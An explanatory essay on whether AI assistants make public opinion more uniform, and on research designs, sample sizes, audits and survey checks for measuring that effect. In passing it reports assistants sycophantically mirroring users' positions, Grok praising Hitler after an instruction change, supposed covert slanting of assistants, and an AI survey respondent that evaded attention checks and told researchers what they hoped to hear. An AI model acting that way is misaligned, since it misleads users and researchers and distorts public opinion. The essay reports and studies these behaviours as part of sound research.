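However, real voters never reach the 98%, because they were not independent even before assistants existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that shared evidence, language and ways of thinking already correlate people's errors. Replacing a misleading newspaper with an assistant might make those errors less damaging.

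Condorcet's result also reverses when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, an independent majority is right about 2% of the time. Copying an assistant that is right 60% of the time raises that to 60%. The people with mistaken economic beliefs in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment may have been in a similar position. Independent judgment is most valuable where people know something that the assistant doesn't, such as how well a college treats its students.

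John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a true belief becomes a mere prejudice if nobody has to defend it, which is a further reason to value minority opinions. An assistant can help by producing the best case for an unpopular view in seconds. But people have to ask for it, and those who already agree with everyone around them have little reason to.

### Who would produce the knowledge?

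Relying on AI could also reduce what society knows, even if the AI gives excellent advice. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the example of investing. Investing well requires general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of the investor's own situation, such as how soon she will need the money. People usually learn both together, and some of the general knowledge they gain reaches others. If an AI recommends an investment that suits the user, she has less reason to study, and other people don't get the general knowledge she would have passed on.

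General knowledge goes out of date, so a community has to keep producing it. When there is less of it, studying becomes less worthwhile, so people put in even less effort. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the researchers' institute at MIT, describes a model in which general knowledge eventually disappears if the AI is accurate enough and people sharply cut their own effort in response. Personal advice then becomes useless too, because nobody understands enough to apply it.

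Something similar could happen with local news. Claude could tell Scott Alexander about the colleges' probation only because somebody had put it on record. The Argument cites Pew research from March 2025 that found people were half as likely to click a link when a search page included an AI summary. If the drop in clicks drives local papers out of business, every assistant will lose access to the same facts at once.

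Acemoglu and his coauthors point to falling activity on Wikipedia and the programming forum Stack Overflow as early evidence. But a programmer who gets a good answer from ChatGPT doesn't need to post the question, so a drop in posts doesn't by itself show that programmers know less.

Their model has drawn several objections. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which the researchers did not measure. It also notes that AI models can increasingly create general knowledge themselves. In an extension of the model where they do, some of the stock survives. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people can't pass their knowledge to younger ones.

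The proposed remedy is also hard to imagine in practice. It calls for a temporary ban on AI agents that give personal recommendations, then a permanent cap on their accuracy. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* describes deliberately imprecise AI as politically and commercially unworkable in most cases. Supporting the institutions that collect and check human knowledge is more realistic, and it also helps in the model.

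*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model of what people end up agreeing on. In the model, everyone starts with one independent piece of evidence and then updates as in the DeGroot model, so they reach agreement with or without AI. The researchers measure how far the final view lies from the simple average of the original evidence.

An AI that learns from people's beliefs and reports back to them changes how much each person's evidence counts. If members of a majority group mostly listen to each other, their evidence already counts for too much, and an AI trained mainly on their beliefs makes this worse. Giving the minority's beliefs more weight in training can correct the problem when the groups are moderately separate, but can overcorrect when they are very separate. If developers retrain the AI too quickly on beliefs it has already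 influenced, practically no choice of training weights improves matters across a range of plausible societies.

In the model, local sources with specialized knowledge, such as community newspapers, reliably helped. Replacing them with a single global AI made people's final beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

### Agreement on values

The jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether the colleges are still on probation. Whether they are worth $48 a year depends partly on how much a voter cares about affordable education compared with lower taxes, and an expert in college finance has no special authority on that. Williams's case for spreading expert knowledge is therefore much weaker for questions of this second kind.

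Assistants nevertheless tend to express particular values. In a test published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper put the same 15 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in different languages. The answers were mostly liberal and secular, even in languages whose typical speakers don't share those values. The test was small, but it reveals a risk that people would miss if they compared the answers only with American voters' views. An answer that seems moderate in Ohio can be far from what most people in Cairo or Jakarta believe.

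Some users will welcome this. A young woman in a conservative society may want to hear arguments for women's rights that nobody around her will make. Users can also ask an assistant to reason from their own religious tradition. In the experiment by Rahman's team, conversations with assistants did not lead people to rank their values more alike. But over many years, if a small community's children ask an assistant the moral questions they would once have asked their elders, they might adopt the majority's values without ever comparing them with their community's.

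### Who controls the answers?

Even if today's answers are mostly accurate and fair, a few companies can change them for a very large number of people. The Argument puts ChatGPT's audience at roughly 900 million people a week. It adds that competing companies hire from the same pool of a few thousand researchers and train on overlapping text, so a user who checks one assistant against another may get the same mistake twice. Roper replies to Williams that society would be swapping media owners for AI owners, who have even less interest in challenging the powerful.

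Governments can press the companies too, as with China's content rules and the American order against "woke AI".

Grok's history offers some reassurance. In 2025, its developer, xAI, instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims and to assume that the media were biased. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI had to undo many of the changes. Grok 4 still leaned left in one later analysis. The Argument concludes that it is hard to push a model away from mainstream liberal ideas. But people noticed this change because it was grotesque. A slight change in which facts an assistant mentions would attract far less attention, and most people in the autocomplete experiments didn't notice that the suggestions they saw were slanted.

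Concentrated influence over public opinion is dangerous whether or not it makes people more alike, and someone who controls an assistant might not want the public to agree. *How Elites Could Shape Mass Preferences as AI Reduces Persuasion Costs* describes a model in which a ruling group pays to change public opinion and needs a majority to enact its policy. If 30% of people support the policy, the group will pay to raise support to just over 50%. Raising it to 80% would be wasteful and would make opinion harder to reverse if the group later wanted the opposite policy. According to *AI, Democracy & Opinion Design*, a summary of the model, a single ruling group therefore moves society toward an even split whenever it intervenes.

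### Would people endorse the way their views changed?

Another approach is to judge how an assistant changes people's minds instead of what they end up believing. A change is acceptable if the person would still endorse it after learning how it came about. Someone who changed her mind after reading accurate arguments from both sides probably would, while someone who discovered that a campaign had secretly slanted her writing assistant probably wouldn't, even if her new view was correct.

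Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, propose that an AI's influence on a user should resemble the influence a deliberative poll would have had on her. *DeliberationBench* is based on measuring AI influence this way. Organizers have run more than 150 of these polls in 50 countries. The standard doesn't require researchers to decide which opinions are right. It also doesn't treat all convergence as harmful, since the American polls brought people's views closer together. The assistants did not have that effect.

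Even if an assistant moves people in the same direction as a poll, it could do so by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side, as Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge. Similar averages can also hide different effects on subgroups, and a different random sample of citizens might have reached other conclusions. Asking users whether they endorse the change is also problematic, because people can misjudge what influenced them, as Cohen's students did.

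The test also applies to each person separately. Each of the 101 voters might reasonably prefer an assistant that is right 90% of the time to their own judgment, which is right 60% of the time. Even if they all knew exactly how the assistant had changed their minds and approved, the majority would still be wrong five times as often as before.

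## How could homogenization be measured?

The strongest evidence would come from a months-long trial that randomly assigned people to assistants with different default answers and checked whether each group's opinions moved toward its assistant's answers. Nobody appears to have run such a trial on political views, but month-long chatbot trials and daily audits of assistants' answers show that it is feasible.

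### What each metric can detect

The standard deviation gives extra weight to people far from the average, so it can miss widespread agreement. Suppose 100 people in each of two towns rate Measure A from 0 to 100. In the first town, half answer 40 and half answer 60. In the second, nearly everyone agrees: 96 people answer 50, two answer 0 and two answer 100. The standard deviation is 10 in both towns. The average distance between pairs of people reflects the agreement, at about 10 points in the first town and 4 in the second. The party gap can miss growing agreement too, because people can converge within each party while the parties stay equally far apart.

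Measures of bimodality show whether opinions form two camps. A common one is (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis, where skewness is how lopsided the distribution is and kurtosis is how heavy its tails are. It equals 1 when people split evenly between two answers and 0.33 for a bell curve. It stays the same if everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward one answer, so it can't detect the simplest kind of homogenization. But it can show whether two camps have merged or only moved closer together.

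Correlations between opinions on different issues could also reveal a shared source. If regular users adopt an assistant's views on both a college tax and a wildlife law, opinions on those two unrelated issues will become correlated, though political parties create such correlations too.

The clearest sign is that users' views move toward the positions their assistant gives when researchers question it. Many things can make people agree more, including a war or a popular president. Few of them would raise support for one policy and lower it for another among Claude's users to match Claude's answers, while moving Grok's users toward Grok's answers.

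*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* uses a related ratio for essays. It divides the distance between AI-assisted and unassisted essays by the sum of that distance and the distance between AI-assisted essays and the AI's own. A voter who moves from 40 to 42 when the assistant is at 60 scores 2/(2 + 18) = 0.1, the same as the weight w. But a voter who moves away from the assistant, from 40 to 38, still scores 2/(2 + 22) ≈ 0.08, because distances are never negative. The weight is better for measuring opinions because it would be −0.1 in this case, showing that the voter moved away.

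Researchers also have to decide which of the assistant's positions to compare users' views with. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that most assistants stopped taking positions and mirrored the user when the test raised an issue indirectly. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, the model moved more than the person. If researchers measured only the final distance between them, they would mistake the model's concessions for influence on the user. It is therefore safest to use the assistant's default answer, recorded before anyone talks to it.

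### How many people a study needs

Studies usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level (80% power). This requires an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

Suppose a study has two groups of n people and opinions have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the difference between the groups' averages is σ√(2/n). To detect a shift of 0.1σ:

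0.1σ = 2.8σ√(2/n), so n = 2 × (2.8/0.1)² ≈ 1,600 per group

For spread, it is easiest to work with the logarithm of the standard deviation. With normally distributed opinions, its standard error is 1/√(2n) in one group and 1/√n for the difference between two. A 5% fall in the standard deviation changes the logarithm by ln(0.95) = −0.0513:

0.0513 = 2.8/√n, so n = (2.8/0.0513)² ≈ 3,000 per group

Asking people for their opinions beforehand reduces both numbers but helps less with spread. If earlier and later answers correlate at ρ, the earlier ones remove a share ρ² of the chance variation in the estimated average, but only ρ⁴ of the chance variation in the estimated spread. The table uses a correlation of 0.8.

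| Effect to detect | People per group, asked once | People per group, also asked beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift of 0.1 standard deviations | 1,600 | 600 |
| 5% fall in standard deviation | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Mean shift of 0.02 standard deviations | 39,000 | 14,000 |
| 2% fall in standard deviation | 19,000 | 11,000 |

Random differences between conversations can also hide a fall in spread, whereas they cancel out in the average.

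But a fall in spread is sometimes easier to detect than a shift in the mean. If an assistant moves everyone 5% of the way to its answer, the mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations only if that answer is two standard deviations from the original mean. In the last two rows of the table, which roughly match the central guess for a single default answer, detecting the fall in spread takes fewer people.

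These figures assume that opinions follow a bell curve. Detecting the 5% fall would take about 1,200 people per group if opinions were spread evenly along the scale, and more than 3,000 if the distribution had heavier tails than a bell curve. The Brown–Forsythe test, which compares how far people are from their group's median, is more reliable when opinions don't follow a bell curve.

A national poll is unlikely to detect homogenization at today's levels of use. If one adult in ten consults an assistant and the spread of opinion across the whole public falls by 0.2%, researchers would need about two million people in each of two surveys to detect the change.

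A survey needs far fewer people to detect whether users move toward their own assistant's answers if it covers many issues. Suppose two assistants' answers are 30 points apart and users give their own assistant's answer a weight of 0.03. The two groups of users end up 0.9 points apart, and detecting that gap on one issue takes about 12,000 people per group. Averaging over 20 issues could reduce that to about 600 if people's answers on different issues were unrelated, but they are partly related, so the reduction would be smaller.

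### Long randomized trials

In the simplest long trial, researchers offer some people free access to an assistant, or pay them to use it, and compare their later opinions with those of people who got no offer. The main problem is that people in the comparison group will use assistants anyway. Suppose the offer raises regular use from 40% to 70%. Only three people in ten have changed their behavior, so the trial needs about 11 times as many participants (1/0.3²) as it would if the offer changed everyone's behavior, or 33,000 per group to detect a 5% fall in the spread of opinions among users. Researchers could recruit people who don't use chatbots, but such people may be unusual, and many will still see AI summaries in search results.

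Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came close to the length of exposure needed to measure homogenization. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. They randomly assigned participants to discuss either British policy debates or personal matters, and varied how warm and sociable the chatbot was. Their main interest was attachment and well-being, so the results don't show whether political views converged.

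But the results do show that findings from a single session can be misleading. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. By contrast, a separate experiment with just one conversation found no detectable difference in belief that AI is conscious, but after a month this belief was about 5 points higher among people who had used the friendlier versions.

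*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. A research proposal, *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, would extend this approach to political attitudes over six months and compare unrestricted use with use of an assistant instructed to give balanced perspectives.

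### Assistants with different defaults

The second design gives everyone an assistant but varies its default answers. Researchers can then test directly whether people move toward the answers they receive, without keeping anyone away from AI. The main problem is that products also differ in tone, answer length and how far they adapt to the user. Fisher's and Aldahoul's teams reduced this problem by using one model with different hidden instructions, but they measured opinions only immediately afterward.

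The six real products that Hewitt and colleagues assigned at random had such similar effects that it would be hard to trace opinions back to a particular one. A long trial should therefore include issues on which audits have found large differences. It could also include factual subjects. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written history summaries shifted opinions even when they were accurate and answered neutral questions.

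This design can also show how much convergence comes from sharing one source. Suppose one assistant's answer is two standard deviations above the public average, another's is two below, and users give their assistant's answer a weight of 0.2. The spread of views falls to 80% of its starting value within each group of users, but only to 89% across both groups combined. Views would therefore converge less in a public divided between these assistants than in one where everyone used the same assistant.

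### Updates, outages and bans

When a company updates its model, researchers can compare how its users' opinions change with how opinions change among users of a product that wasn't updated. In principle, this is a large, cheap experiment on real users.

One problem with comparing users before and after a model update is that people often choose when to switch. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when it became available, and early adopters may differ from people who wait. An automatic update that reaches everyone on the same day avoids this problem. But *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a new model can also change which tasks people attempt, so the conversations before and after even an automatic update may not be comparable.

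Researchers also need to know when the update happened. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic twice a day for 30 days, through the interfaces ordinary users see. He asked them to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States, and to rate 15 possible reforms.

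He found three changes that users would hardly have noticed. Mistral's judgments became milder and less confident on the day the company moved his account to a new interface. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the reforms as less contested on the six days when it reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave far more scores of zero, and Anthropic's published instructions for the model did not explain the increase. A researcher who relied on release announcements would have misdated or missed some of these changes.

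National bans are easier to date. Italy blocked ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, and access returned about a month later. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. A similar study of opinions would need a survey that was already running in all three countries when the ban began.

The main problem with studying a ban is that people get around it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found a jump in Italian searches for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, on the first working day after the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) attributes the brief drop in output to users looking for and finding workarounds. The users most determined to evade a ban are probably also the ones an assistant influences most, so a ban study would tend to underestimate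 the assistant's effect. Outages are harder to evade because nobody can reach the service, but they usually last only hours. They might affect what people write that day, but would hardly change a settled opinion.

A product launch can serve the same purpose, as in the Reddit study by Wang and colleagues, as long as researchers measure opinions and not just posts.

### Panels linked to chat logs

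The weakest of these designs tracks people's opinions over time and compares those who consulted an assistant about an issue with those who didn't. It is much more useful if participants donate their chat logs, because researchers can then see what each person asked and what the assistant answered, and test whether the person's opinion moved toward that answer.

People can already donate their chat histories to researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants used their right of access under European data protection law to request their ChatGPT histories, then donated them and completed a survey. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) combined complete ChatGPT histories with demographic surveys from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Neither project repeatedly asked the same people a set of political questions.

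The main threat is selection, because people who ask about a tax may already be changing their minds about it, and people who donate their conversations differ from those who refuse. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of the chatbot service Character.AI donated their logs. Longer-term users, single people and those who disclosed more were more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being were less likely to. The researchers used a statistical model to correct for this, but such a model can miss relevant differences.

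Each further request for data also shrinks the sample. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) started with 767 weekly ChatGPT users who had donated their histories for an earlier study, but only 425 of them agreed to share their records from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

### Separating the verdict from the reasons

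Unlike these designs, a shorter experiment could show whether people defer to an assistant or find its arguments convincing. Researchers could choose a little-known ballot measure and randomly pick a side for the assistant to favor. Some participants would see only its verdict, some only reasons for that side, some both, and the rest only a neutral description of the measure. Half of each group would also learn that their own party takes the opposite side, making eight groups.

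The table shows one possible result among people who see no party cue, as average support for the assistant's side out of 100.

| | No reasons | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **No verdict** | 50 | 56 |
| **Verdict** | 54 | 57 |

Here the verdict adds 4 points on its own but only 1 when people also see reasons, which would suggest that they use it as a substitute for information. If it added 4 points with or without the reasons, people would be deferring to the assistant beyond the effect of its arguments. Adding the party cue then tests how strong that deference is. If the party cue eliminated the effect of the verdict but not of the reasons, people would be following the party's cue over the assistant's, but the assistant's arguments would still be influencing them.

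Reasons can also reveal a position, since someone who reads three arguments for a tax will probably guess that the assistant supports it. The researchers should therefore ask participants afterwards which side they thought the assistant was on, and include a version with balanced reasons. They would also need a policy measure with well-known supporters and opponents in each party, so that either party cue would be true.

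Parts of this experiment have already been run. Krügel and colleagues removed the reasons from ChatGPT's moral advice, while Tappin, Berinsky and Rand combined party leaders' cues with opposing arguments. Kim and colleagues varied both a chatbot's supposed party and whether it agreed with the user. The full experiment would need about 3,100 people in total to detect a verdict effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 12,600 to detect whether including reasons changes that effect by 0.1 standard deviations.

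### Changes that can look like influence

Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually extreme answers to be followed by more moderate ones, can look like persuasion. Suppose the public average is 50 and repeated answers have a correlation of 0.8. People who first answered 90 will average about 82 the second time, even if nothing influenced them. If they talked between the two answers to an assistant whose position was 60, they would seem to have moved 8 of the 30 points toward it, which implies a weight of 0.27 on the assistant's position. That is more than most experiments have found for chatbots told to persuade. Researchers can detect this false effect with a control group, and Jiang and colleagues found that the distance to the model's position shrank somewhat in their control group.

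The limits of a scale can also make people seem to agree more than they do. Suppose five people rate a policy at 70, 80, 90, 95 and 100 on a scale that ends at 100, and each becomes 20 points more favorable. Four of them now answer 100 and one answers 90, so the standard deviation falls from 10.8 to 4, although they would still differ on a longer scale. Questions with average answers near the middle leave more room for movement. It also helps to ask several questions per issue, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with a three-item scale.

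Participants may also guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. If a whole group makes the same guess, its answers converge. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) disguised its purpose by telling participants that they were contributing diverse opinions to train AI, and by presenting the argument with a chatbot as a role-playing game. A long trial could measure opinions in a survey that looks unrelated. The control group's activity also matters. Simply using a chatbot might have changed opinions about rules for chatbots, so Hewitt and colleagues had their control group chat with one about travel.

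If people with an assistant pass on its answers to friends in the control group, opinions change in both groups, and this spillover makes the assistant's effect look smaller than it is. Researchers can reduce spillover by assigning everyone in a town or workplace to the same group, but this requires more participants because neighbors tend to have similar opinions. With 50 people per town and a correlation of 0.02 between neighbors' opinions, the required sample roughly doubles.

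### When AI answers the survey

AI-written survey answers are a particular problem for this research because they can make people's views look more alike than they are. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared answers people wrote before ChatGPT existed with those from language models. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, which could hide real differences in people's attitudes.

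Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that kept a consistent identity and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this shows what an AI can do when given a survey, not that AI respondents can join a managed panel undetected. They distinguish both cases from human participants asking AI for help.

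Fully automated answers seem rare so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, which outsiders can't test. The researchers suspect most of the flagged responses came from older, cruder bots.

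Sehgal and colleagues measured the third case directly by matching donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 Prolific submissions. Participants had used ChatGPT for 1% of them. Of the assisted submissions, 55% involved subjective answers, such as attitudes or preferences. The true share of AI-assisted submissions may be higher, since most of the donors also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't observe.

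If a share q of survey respondents let AI answer for them, and the AI always gives the average answer, the measured standard deviation falls to √(1 − q) times its true value. When q is 1%, the fall is 0.5%, which is small compared with a real 5% fall but a quarter the size of a real 2% fall. When q is 16%, the fall is about 8%. If the AI answers clustered far from the average, they could increase the measured spread instead.

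The bias is worse if the groups in a study differ in how often they use AI. In Sehgal's data, heavier ChatGPT users were more likely to get help with their answers. A comparison of heavy and light users could therefore find less varied answers among the heavy users even if their real opinions were just as diverse.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends tracking keystrokes, asking about AI use and including open-ended attention checks, though its experiments found that telling people not to use AI had less effect than some other measures. Researchers could also interview some participants in person. No check can settle every case, because someone who asks ChatGPT what to think about a tax and then gives its answer as her own view may be cheating on the survey or may have just formed that opinion. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI can make measuring opinion harder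 to distinguish from manufacturing it.

### A monitoring scheme

A monitoring scheme would need regular audits of assistants' answers, data on who asks about what, and a panel of people who report their opinions several times a year.

The audits should run daily and test the products people actually use. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) shows that this is possible on a large scale. In that study, 12 models answered more than 12,000 questions over more than 100 days. Auditors should ask each question several times, because answers vary by chance. In Vasilyev's audit, two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, compared with 0.67 to 0.88 for most pairs of different chatbots. Auditors should also vary the user's politics in otherwise identical conversations, as Timoneda did, and save every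 reply, since a company can withdraw a model at any time.

*LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on the subject, argues that test questions must resemble what real users ask. It also suggests that universities share the work, because large audits can cost more than one research team can afford.

The panel should ask about the same issues as the audits, including some on which assistants agree, some on which they differ and some on which they take no position. Vasilyev's list would be a useful start. On average, all five configurations scored the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations positively and those of both Trump administrations negatively, so the panel could check whether users' judgments of the same actions move in those directions. When an audit finds that one product's answer has changed, the next survey can test whether the views of that product's users have shifted relative to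 everyone else's.

The panel could follow 5,000 regular users and 5,000 non-users. If their answers had a correlation of 0.8 between surveys, it could detect a difference between the groups of about 0.8 points out of 100 in how far their averages moved on a single issue, or about 3% in how much their spread changed. The panel also needs to record who consulted an assistant about which issues. If only one user in ten asks about an issue, and those who ask give the assistant's answer a weight of 0.03, a 30-point change in the default answer would move the average user by 0.09 points, which is too little for the panel to detect.

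No single organization holds everything the scheme requires.

| Data | Who holds it | What outside researchers can get |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants' answers | Anyone who asks and saves them | Answers from current models, and archives of earlier audits |
| Private conversations | The companies that run the assistants | Donated histories and public collections such as WildChat |
| Who sees AI summaries in search results | Search companies, mainly Google | Test searches and people's own reports |
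| Opinions over time | Universities and polling organizations | Survey data, usually without chat logs |

Public collections can't replace company data, and Zu warns against treating them as ready-made evidence of attitudes.

AI companies could do much more with their own user data. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI showed users a short survey inside ChatGPT, linked their answers to internal account identifiers, and used automated labels to analyze their conversations. The survey asked about users' views of ChatGPT, not their politics. By adding political questions and repeating the survey, OpenAI could track whether users' opinions moved toward ChatGPT's answers. Outside researchers could check the results only if OpenAI gave them access to the linked data, which would need strong protection because it would connect people's political views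 to their private conversations.
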